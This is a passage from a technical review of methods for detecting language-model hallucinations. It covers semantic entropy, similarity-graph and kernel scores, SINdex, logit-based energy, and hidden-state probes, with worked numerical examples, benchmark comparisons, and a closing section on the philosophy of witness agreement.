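This length normalization assumes that uncertainty does not, on average, depend on an answer's length. Farquhar and colleagues write that it has had some empirical success but "little theoretical justification in the literature". In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, it made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where most reference answers are a word or two. After normalization, the weights are no longer probabilities of answers. Ten answers with a weight of 0.9 each add up to 9, so the weights must be divided by their total.

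The discrete version ignores the token probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the samples. If *n*ᵢ of the *M* answers fall into cluster *C*ᵢ, then

*P*(*C*ᵢ) = *n*ᵢ / *M*

This version needs only the text of the answers, and it avoids the question of length altogether.

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, wording each answer differently. Six answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V. The weights below are invented.

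| Meaning | Answers | Share of answers | Sum of weights | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G12C | 6 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.65 |
| G12D | 3 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.28 |
| G12V | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The discrete score is 0.898 and the weighted score is 0.820, both in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If all ten answers had given the same mutation, right or wrong, both scores would be 0, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.303.

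The weighted and discrete versions can differ more when answers are short and the same string comes up repeatedly. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) restates the weighted version with sums over the samples, so a string that appears six times counts six times. Its probability then enters twice, through how often the model produces it and through its weight. If the model gives the bare answers "G12C", "G12D" and "G12V" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ten samples match these proportions, the weighted score is 0.59, while the discrete score is 0.898, which equals the entropy of the three probabilities.

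In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used a different formula, the average of −ln *P*(*C*ᵢ) over the clusters, which gives a rare meaning as much influence as a common one. For the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.34. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with the new formula, which performed much better. Results reported for "semantic entropy" may therefore be based on either formula.

### How much ten samples can miss

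Entropy computed from a small sample is too low on average because the sample can miss rare answers. If a model gives a second answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time, giving a score of 0. McCabe and colleagues treated the weighted score from 100 samples as the true value and found that the discrete score from ten samples was lower on average.

They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species live in a forest from the few that they have seen. Species seen only once suggest that there are more to find. A simple estimate of how much a sample has covered is

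coverage = 1 − (number of meanings seen once) / (number of answers)

One of the three meanings in the sotorasib sample appears only once among the ten answers, so the sample's coverage is 0.9. Dividing three by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 3.3 meanings. McCabe and colleagues combined this type of estimate with a second estimate of the number of meanings and used the result to adjust the entropy. The adjusted score was closer to the 100-sample value in all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. For Gemma 2 on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64 to 0.78.

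A more accurate estimate of semantic entropy does not necessarily detect errors better, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The adjusted entropy detected wrong answers better than the plain discrete version, but the estimated number of meanings alone did as well as or better than many more elaborate methods. Kuhn and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, at 0.66 against 0.77. Most of semantic entropy's ability to detect errors on TriviaQA therefore seems to come from grouping the answers by meaning rather than from the entropy formula applied afterwards.

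### Clusters that depend on the order of the answers

Comparing an answer with only one member of each cluster is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Sameness of meaning is at least nearly transitive, but a classifier's labels are not, because it sometimes labels two answers as equivalent when their meanings are only close.

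Suppose that a model answers the encephalitis question with "the brain" four times, "the central nervous system" three times and "the brain and spinal cord" three times. The classifier correctly treats "the central nervous system" as equivalent to "the brain and spinal cord", but it also treats it as equivalent to "the brain", which is the mistake in the blog post. It does not treat "the brain" and "the brain and spinal cord" as equivalent. The clusters therefore depend on which answer comes first.

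| First answer | Resulting clusters | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The central nervous system | All ten together | 0 |
| The brain | 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| The brain and spinal cord | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |

The same ten answers can thus look completely certain or fairly uncertain, depending only on their order. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can affect the clusters, but they found no noticeable problem when they inspected the output, since most of the equivalences were clear-cut. That is plausible for trivia, where answers are usually names or dates, but less so for explanations, whose meanings can be more or less similar.

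A program can remove the dependence on order by comparing every pair of answers and merging any that are linked by a chain of equivalences. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, does this and adds a filter to stop answers with opposite meanings from merging. The same answers then always produce the same result, but a single false equivalence is enough to join two large clusters. In the encephalitis example, all ten answers would always end up in one cluster, giving a score of 0.

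### The 2024 test and its baselines

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary-school word problems). Some of these datasets come with passages that contain the answers. The researchers withheld the passages because models that were given them made too few mistakes to study.

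Six open models from 2023 answered each question in one sentence: LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). The score came from ten samples per question. GPT-4 decided whether a separate low-temperature answer matched the reference answer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other scores. One of them, naive entropy, uses the length-normalized probabilities of the sampled answers without clustering them, so comparing the two shows what the clustering adds.

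P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model judge its own answer. The prompt lists the sampled answers as "brainstormed" ideas, presents one of them as the proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true". The prompt also contains up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts, so the method needs some questions with known answers.

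Embedding regression needs more of them. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the answer will be right. The probe's input is the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it predicts a token.

The table gives the mean AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Needs questions with known answers? | Mean AUROC |
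|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Yes, up to 20 | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | No | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Yes, for training | 0.687 |

The discrete version did about as well as the weighted one. Results were stable, at 0.78 to 0.81 for every model family and size. The gain of 0.10 over naive entropy is the clearest result, because both scores are computed from the same samples and probabilities.

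In one example of the kind of error the method catches, LLaMA 2 70B was asked about the function of the protein STARD10 and answered that it regulates the mTOR pathway, which controls cell growth. The model gave a different function in each of three more samples: organizing the cell's internal skeleton, regulating the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and breaking down fats in the liver. According to the reference answer, STARD10 transports lipids. Each of the model's answers sounds plausible on its own, and only the disagreement among them reveals the error.

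P(True) did worse even though its prompt shows the model the same disagreement among the answers. The spread of the answers evidently contained information about errors that these models did not use when they judged an answer directly. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

They also infer from the embedding regression result that confabulations make up a large part of the errors. A trained classifier can in principle detect errors of any kind, including consistent ones, yet this one did worse than semantic entropy, which detects only disagreement. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a simple classifier trained on a few hundred questions may just be poor at detecting errors of any kind. The AUROC of 0.790 is better evidence, since semantic entropy could not have reached it if most wrong answers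 had been consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not catch consistent mistakes. In the blog post, they recommend it for ruling out a "careless error". They estimate that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, although they consider about five samples sufficient.

### Scoring the claims in a longer text

A biography contains many claims, and two biographies of one person rarely contain the same ones. Comparing them whole would nearly always show a difference in meaning. Writing each sentence again and comparing the versions doesn't help much either, because one version may turn to the person's family and the next to their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ask about each claim separately:

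1. A language model splits the text into individual factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the part of the text that comes before the claim.
4. The program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
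5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

A model might claim that Edith Marlowe designed the Alder Bridge. Asked "Who designed the bridge?" three times, it might answer Thomas Reeve, then Marlowe, then Henry Cole. Counting the original claim, Marlowe has two answers and the others have one each, which gives an entropy of 1.04. Another question might be "What did Edith Marlowe do for the county?" If the model answers "designed the bridge" all three times, the entropy is 0. The average for the two questions is 0.52, so a badly chosen question can halve the measured uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues identify writing these questions as the main source of errors.

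The researchers tested the procedure on biographies of 21 people written by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They chose people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, so that the model would have some information about them but not much. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers found 45 to be false. GPT-4 often declined to answer the follow-up questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigned the maximum entropy.

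Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than either of two baselines, a version of P(True) and a direct question about whether the claim was likely to be true. It also gave higher accuracy on the remaining claims when up to 20% were removed, starting with the riskiest, but P(True) was slightly better beyond that point. The test had only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, so an AUROC of about 0.75 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 in either direction, and more if errors about the same person tend to occur together. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, with 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for these 21 short texts.

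For this test the researchers used an NLI model and loosened the rule for equivalence, because the model missed some equivalent answers. Two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This helps when a short answer is less detailed than the claim, but it makes the rule even less transitive. For example, "1931" matches both "May 1931" and "June 1931", which contradict each other. If "1931" comes first, all three go into one cluster.

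Including the earlier text in the prompt creates another difficulty, because if that text contains a false statement, the new answers may all follow from it and agree. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a pattern that fits this. In long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the semantic entropy of an unsupported claim was 28% to 34% lower when it directly followed another unsupported claim than when it was the first in a run. For the largest of the four, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also nearly four times as many later claims as first ones (10,900 against 2,858).

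Chakrabarti overstates the problem by describing the method as going blind on these claims, since their entropy was lower but not zero. The comparison also leaves out supported claims. If their entropy falls in the same way as a text goes on, the ranking of false claims above true ones might hardly change. Still, applying one fixed threshold to a whole text should catch the first invention more often than the ones built on it.

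### Results on newer models

The models in the 2024 test were already old when the paper appeared, and later results vary widely. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small models released between late 2024 and 2025 on TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.844 for Qwen3 4B, 0.823 for Ministral 8B and 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B. Three of the four did better than the 2024 average, though TriviaQA is one of the easier question sets for this method. Scores differed by up to 0.13 among these models of similar size, whereas the 2024 results were steady. Many of Qwen3's answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy of about 0, so the score could not rank them.

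Villani, Deshpande and colleagues got much lower figures in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). They tested ten models on eight question sets, with ten samples at temperature 1. Five of the sets are the ones from 2024, but with a later edition of SQuAD. The table shows their results averaged over those five.

| Model | Weighted version | Discrete version |
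|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Llama 2 models average 0.63 in the last row, but they also took part in the 2024 test, where every model scored at least 0.78. The age of the models can't explain this gap, so most of it must come from the set-up. The last row therefore doesn't show that the method fails on newer models.

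Several differences could have contributed. Villani and colleagues clustered the answers with an NLI model instead of GPT-3.5. Their edition of SQuAD contains unanswerable questions, which Farquhar and colleagues had excluded because such questions are meant to provoke mistakes. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged whether the open models' answers were correct, and its wrong verdicts pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Some sets contained few errors, only 4% in one case on TriviaQA, which makes their results imprecise. NQ-Open gave some of the lowest results, possibly because many of its questions have more than one valid answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the same explanation for its own low scores on NQ-Open.

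The ranking of the baselines also changed. P(True) was often close to chance, scoring between 0.40 and 0.58 for Llama 2 13B. For GPT-4o-mini, both the average token entropy of a single answer and discrete semantic entropy did better than weighted semantic entropy on all eight question sets, and token entropy took a fraction of the computation. In another comparison from 2026, *BEACON* reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. The advantage that Farquhar and colleagues measured therefore depends on the clustering, the questions and the judge, and a developer should check it on the intended task before adopting a method that needs ten samples.

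None of these tests covers a leading model of late 2026, and most such models reason at length before they answer. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) suggests that this reasoning might make the entropy of the final answer less informative. On questions about which objects appear in an image, the entropy of the final answer had an AUROC of 0.492 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, no better than chance, while the entropy of its reasoning reached 0.647. A plausible explanation is that the model settles on an answer while reasoning and is then almost certain to give it. For a second reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the entropy of the answer still reached 0.716, so the problem does not affect every reasoning model.

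This score was simpler than semantic entropy and did not cluster answers by meaning. For a reasoning model, a program would presumably have to sample new reasoning for each answer, because ten answers drawn after the same chain of reasoning would mostly repeat its conclusion. Ten separate chains might still not disagree often enough to reveal a guess, and testing this takes more compute as the reasoning gets longer.

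## Similarity graphs, probability-based scores and internal probes

Semantic entropy has three weaknesses that later methods were designed to fix. It treats any two answers as either the same or completely different. It needs about ten answers to every question, which multiplies the computation required. It is also zero whenever all the answers agree, even if they are wrong.

### Graded similarity in place of clusters

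Whether two answers mean the same thing is often a matter of degree. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. Its method records the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix instead of sorting the answers into clusters.

Suppose a model is asked which organ encephalitis inflames and gives three answers: "the brain", "the central nervous system" and "the liver". In this example, which uses invented numbers, an NLI model gives a probability of 0.95 that the first answer entails the second and 0.25 that the second entails the first. The similarity of the two answers is the average, 0.6. The NLI model finds no entailment between "the liver" and either of the other answers.

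| | Brain | Central nervous system | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Central nervous system | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Liver | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest score uses the row totals, or degrees, which are 1.6, 1.6 and 1. Dividing each degree by the number of answers gives that answer's confidence, which is 0.53 for the first two and 0.33 for "the liver". The uncertainty of the whole question is the average of one minus the similarity over all nine entries, which is coincidentally also 0.53. Semantic entropy gives only one number per question, so it can't be used to choose among the three answers.

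Other scores use the matrix's spectrum, the set of its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Here the eigenvalues are 1.6 for an equal mix of the first two answers, 0.4 for the difference between them, and 1 for "the liver". The more the answers resemble each other, the more of the eigenvalues' sum comes from a few large ones.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a continuous count of meanings. They divide each entry *w*ᵢⱼ by √(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ), where *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are the degrees of the two answers, and subtract the result from the identity matrix. This gives the normalized graph Laplacian, with eigenvalues λₖ, and the score is

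number of meanings ≈ Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 0.75, so the count is 2.25 meanings. It would be 3 if the first two answers had nothing in common and 2 if they were equivalent. A third score, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of the Laplacian as coordinates for the answers and measures how far each answer is from the center.

In tests by Lin and colleagues with 20 answers per question, keeping only the half of the TriviaQA questions with the lowest degree-based uncertainty raised LLaMA's accuracy from 62% to about 90%. Using only three answers per question still gave much of the benefit. The choice among the three formulas mattered less than the way similarity was measured. Entailment worked better than counting answers as similar whenever they did not contradict each other, because useless answers rarely contradict anything. When asked why the plague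 that struck Athens was so devastating, one model gave answers including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were", yet its contradiction-based score indicated that it was fairly certain.

### Entropy computed from the spectrum

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, compute an entropy directly from the eigenvalues. They rescale the similarity matrix, which they call a kernel, so that its eigenvalues add up to one, and then use the usual formula:

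kernel language entropy = −Σₖ λₖ ln λₖ

The example matrix divided by three has eigenvalues of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which give an entropy of 0.97. Semantic entropy would be 0.64 if the program merged the first two answers and 1.10 if it kept them apart. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure equals semantic entropy when every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the answers form clean clusters.

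In practice they replace the raw similarities with a heat kernel, which treats similarity like heat that spreads along links between the answers for a time *t*. Each link's weight is the sum of the scores for the two directions of the pair, where entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0. The kernel is e^(−*tL*), where *L* is the matrix of degrees minus the matrix of weights. If "the brain" entails "the central nervous system" and the reverse is neutral, the link has a weight of 1.5. The similarity of the two answers is then 0.15 at *t* = 0.1 and 0.91 at *t* = 1, and the entropy of the three answers falls from 1.09 to 0.76. The score therefore depends on *t*, which has nothing to do with the model's knowledge, although default settings did about as well as ones tuned on 100 questions per dataset.

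Nikitin and colleagues' method beat semantic entropy in most of 60 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the heat-kernel version had a mean AUROC of 0.79 over five question sets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True), which asks the model to judge its own answer. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the corresponding figures were 0.79, 0.75 and 0.74. Some of the gain over semantic entropy may come from a weak baseline. Nikitin and colleagues clustered answers with a small NLI model and got lower figures for semantic entropy than Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5.

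Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add two refinements. First, they measure the similarity of two answers as the geometric mean of an embedding similarity and a two-way entailment score, so both must be high for the answers to rate as similar. Second, they use the eigenvectors of the resulting graph to compute how strongly each answer belongs to each of several overlapping groups. They then average the answers' embeddings within each group, weighted by these strengths, and build a kernel from the averages.

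The second refinement replaces the entropy formula with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order α:

Rényi entropy = ln(Σₖ λₖ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. Higher values of α give small eigenvalues less influence, which helps if those eigenvalues mostly reflect noise in the similarity scores. With α = 2, the three eigenvalues in the example give an entropy of 0.88. The smallest contributes 4% of the sum inside the logarithm, compared with 28% of the ordinary entropy.

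Li and Du tested four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, with ten answers per question. The table shows the average of their 16 results for each score.

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rényi entropy with overlapping groups | 0.819 |
| Degree (average similarity) | 0.814 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.808 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.800 |
| Continuous count of meanings | 0.782 |

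The most elaborate method scores highest, but simply averaging the similarities comes within 0.005 of it. The lead is doubtful because Li and Du chose α = 2 after comparing six values on the same four question sets with one of the four models. On that model, the method scored 0.796 with α close to 1, below both degree and semantic entropy. Graded similarity seems to help a little, and how a developer then uses the matrix seems to matter much less.

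None of these scores detects the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Every entry of the matrix is then 1, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and both entropies are zero.

### SINdex and clustering by embedding

*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban et al., 2025) keeps the clusters but forms them with sentence embeddings instead of an NLI model. An encoder turns each answer, together with the question, into a vector. Each answer starts in its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the average cosine similarity between the closest pair falls below 0.95.

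In one of their examples, a model answers six times which planet is third from the sun. Three answers name Earth, two name Saturn and one names Mars. One Saturn answer, "It is not Earth, it's Saturn", entails the other, "The answer is Saturn", but the reverse does not hold, so requiring two-way entailment puts them in separate clusters. It also separates the hedged "I think it could be Earth" from the other two Earth answers. The NLI model finds five clusters, with an entropy of 1.56, while the embeddings give the expected three, with an entropy of 1.01.

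The SINdex score also takes account of how tight each cluster is. If *p*ᵢ is a cluster's share of the answers and *c*ᵢ is the average cosine similarity within it, then

SINdex = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)

Looser clusters can lower SINdex, although Abdaljalil and colleagues state that they always raise it. The function −*x* ln *x* rises only until *x* reaches about 0.37, so shrinking a share that is already below that value lowers its contribution. For example, five equal clusters have an entropy of 1.61, but their SINdex is 1.58 if each has an internal similarity of 0.96. The error has little practical effect, because the clustering rule keeps the internal similarity at 0.95 or above. Nearly all of the method's performance must therefore come from the clusters.

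For Llama 2 7B Chat, Abdaljalil and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.86 on four question sets, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. However, they marked an answer as correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the reference answer exceeded 0.95, using the same encoder that formed the clusters. Errors in this encoder's embeddings would distort the score and the marking in the same way, which could make the method look better than it is.

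In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) got a mean of only 0.74 for SINdex with the same model and question sets. Other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. The embeddings are also a concern because encoders place "Sydney" close to "Canberra". Li and Du varied the mix of their two similarity measures and got the worst results when they relied almost entirely on embeddings.

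### What probabilities show when all the answers agree

A model can give ten identical answers without being certain. Suppose it assigns G12D a probability of 0.92 for one question and 0.999 for another. With Farquhar and colleagues' cutoff at a combined probability of 0.9, it would answer G12D every time for both questions. Even without that cutoff, ten draws at 0.92 would all be G12D 43% of the time. When all ten answers agree for each question, the entropy of both samples is zero, although the model's probabilities differ.

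A score can use those probabilities directly, usually as the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a single answer, or as the exponential of that average, called perplexity. For the token that names the mutation, −ln *p* is 0.083 in the less certain case and 0.001 in the more certain one. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the software already computes the probabilities when it writes the answer.

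However, these probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "Paris" or "It's Paris". On TriviaQA, Yao and colleagues found that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.74 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 0.52 to 0.55 for Llama 2 7B Chat and two Qwen3 models.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on four question sets in *CausalGaze*. Perplexity averaged 0.57 and semantic entropy averaged 0.66. These averages are rough because several baseline figures are identical for two different question sets, which may be a copying error. Villani and colleagues' contrary result for GPT-4o-mini suggests that such scores vary a lot in usefulness between models.

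*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits, the raw scores that the network computes for every possible token before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose that the logits for C, D and V are 2, 10 and 1 for one question and 12, 20 and 11 for another. D gets a probability of 99.95% in both cases, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall level. Ma and colleagues argue that this level carries information, citing earlier findings that classifiers produce higher logits on inputs resembling their training data.

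Their method samples *n* answers and clusters them as before. The energy of a cluster is

energy = −(1/*n*) Σ (average logit of the tokens in an answer)

where the sum runs over the answers in the cluster. Lower energy means less risk. If five answers agree and their average logit is 20, the energy is −20. If five answers agree with an average logit of 12, it is −12, so the second question looks riskier, although semantic entropy is zero for both. A cluster with only three of the five answers and an average logit of 20 also gets −12. The score thus combines agreement with the level of the logits.

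The table gives AUROC for two models on TriviaQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns cover only questions where all of a model's answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy scores 0.50 on these by definition.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Share wrong when all answers agree | Semantic Energy when all answers agree |
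|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 14% | 0.66 |

The logits therefore contain only a little evidence about errors that the model repeats. At 0.59 to 0.67, about a third or more of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer are still ranked in the wrong order.

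Training also doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only as a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize networks. A threshold that works for one model therefore has no meaning for another. Their experiments don't compare the method with single-answer likelihood, so they don't show how much of the gain requires logits rather than ordinary probabilities.

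### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, or list of numbers, for every token. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a probe to predict from these numbers whether the model's answers would disagree:

1. For each training question, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and the program stores a hidden state.
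2. The model writes ten more answers at temperature 1, and the program computes their discrete semantic entropy.
3. A threshold divides the questions into high and low entropy. The program chooses the threshold that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

For a new question with hidden state *h*, the predicted probability of high entropy is

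1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

where *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. This takes one multiplication per number in the hidden state, and the model doesn't have to write any extra answers. Training needs no correct answers either, only questions.

The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did nearly as well using the hidden state at the end of the question, so a program could decline a question before the model generates any of the answer.

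Many questions in BioASQ, the biomedical set, call for a yes or no, which leaves little room for disagreement. A probe can score well just by recognizing that type of question, which would explain the high result there. In a second, more convincing experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training had included no such passages.

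Kossen and colleagues compared how well the entropy probes detect wrong answers with how well accuracy probes do, which are trained directly on whether answers were correct. On question sets like those in the training data, the average difference was small, ranging from 2.0 points of AUROC in favor of the accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favor of the entropy probes. On a question set left out of training, the entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. This may be because an accuracy probe learns which subjects a model is bad at, which doesn't help with a new subject. The entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten answers.

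Even a perfect entropy probe would miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses. If a model gives the wrong answer G12D ten times out of ten, the training label for that question is "low entropy", so the probe learns to treat such cases as safe. A probe trained on correctness can in principle learn to flag them, so its poor transfer to new subjects is worth fixing.

### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

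Yao and colleagues try to fix it by removing what the answer's hidden state shares with the question's. If *h*_A is the hidden state at the end of the answer and *h*_Q the one at the end of the question, they keep

*v* = *h*_A − ((*h*_A·*h*_Q) / |*h*_Q|²) *h*_Q

The remainder is orthogonal to the question's hidden state. The idea is that most of the variation between subjects lies along the question's direction, so a classifier that never receives that component can't rely on it. The program also selects the layers and individual hidden-state values that best separate right from wrong answers in training.

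The table shows the mean AUROC on BioASQ for four models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. SAPLMA, an older probe trained on correctness, uses the answer's hidden state as it is.

| Method | Trained on BioASQ | Trained only on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| New probe, remainder and question | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| New probe, remainder only | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| SINdex, ten answers, no training | 0.78 | 0.78 |

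Removing the question's direction nearly eliminates the loss on the new subject, and the computation takes under 2% of the time needed to write the answer. Adding the question's hidden state helps on familiar subjects and hurts on unfamiliar ones, as the theory predicts. But in the last column, SINdex did better than every probe for all four models. Sampling ten answers was still more accurate for questions unlike any in the training data.

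The longest answers in Kossen and colleagues' study were single sentences of about 100 characters. Since a model produces a hidden state for every token, a probe could in principle score each claim in a longer text as the model finishes writing it. Training such a probe would require a label for every claim. With Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for long texts, each label would require 18 new answers, though developers would only have to generate them once.

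### Computing cost and access

Generating the answers usually takes far more compute than comparing them. A full similarity matrix for ten answers takes 90 runs of an NLI model, one for each pair in each direction. Clustering takes 18 runs if all the answers agree and up to 90 if none do. SINdex takes ten runs of a small encoder. Abdaljalil and colleagues measured a 60-fold speedup over NLI clustering, but they used 200 answers per question. With ten answers, SINdex saves only a small part of the total compute.

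Generating fewer answers saves more computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method and reaches the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average, or about six instead of ten.

| Method | Access needed | Answers per question | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, discrete version | Text | About 10 | Close meanings count as fully different; zero when all agree |
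| Graph and kernel scores | Text | 3 to 20 | More comparisons; lowest risk when all agree |
| SINdex | Text | About 10 | Related but conflicting answers can merge |
| Single-answer likelihood | Token probabilities | 1 | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about facts |
| Semantic Energy | Logits | Several | Thresholds don't carry over between models |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 1, or none | Less accurate than sampling; misses repeated errors |
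| Probe trained on correctness | Hidden states | 1 | Needs marked answers; often fails on new subjects |

The choice of method often depends on the access required, shown in the access column. Users of a commercial model may get token probabilities, but they can't recover the logits from these, because softmax removes their overall level. Hidden states are normally available only to the company that runs the model or to users of open models.

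Anyone with access to the model's internal states can combine a probe with a check that samples more answers. Suppose the probe checks every answer and flags 20% of them, and the model writes ten more answers only for those. The model then writes an average of three answers per question instead of eleven, but errors that the probe does not flag never reach the second check.

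## Errors that stay the same in every sample

Every method that compares a model's answers with each other assumes that agreement is evidence of truth. Philosophers worked out when this assumption holds long before language models existed. Their conditions explain why comparing samples detects guesses but not errors that the model has learned.

### When agreement between witnesses is evidence

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, uses a robbery to show why coherence is persuasive. The police question three unreliable witnesses. One says that John was at the scene, another that he owns a gun, and the third that he moved a large sum to his bank account soon after the robbery. No single report would settle the matter, but together they make a strong case against him.

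Philosophers disagree about how much credibility the reports must have on their own before coherence can justify believing them. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that coherence can amplify credibility the reports already have but cannot create it. Laurence BonJour thought in 1985 that coherence could justify beliefs even if the reports had no credibility of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the dispute in detail.

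For witnesses who name the same person, the arithmetic favors Lewis. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* imagines a crime with ten suspects, each with a 0.1 probability of being guilty. One of them is Smith. Suppose that each witness independently names the culprit with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. Each witness who names Smith then multiplies the odds that Smith did it by

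*r* / ((1 − *r*)/9)

If *r* is 0.3, the factor is 3.86, and the probability that Smith is guilty rises to 0.30 after one witness, 0.62 after two and 0.86 after three. If *r* is 0.1, the witnesses are guessing and the factor is exactly 1, so the probability stays the same however many of them name Smith. If *r* is below 0.1, their agreement lowers the probability that he is guilty. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) cites general proofs by Huemer, by Olsson, and by Bovens and Hartmann that, under certain conditions, coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim.

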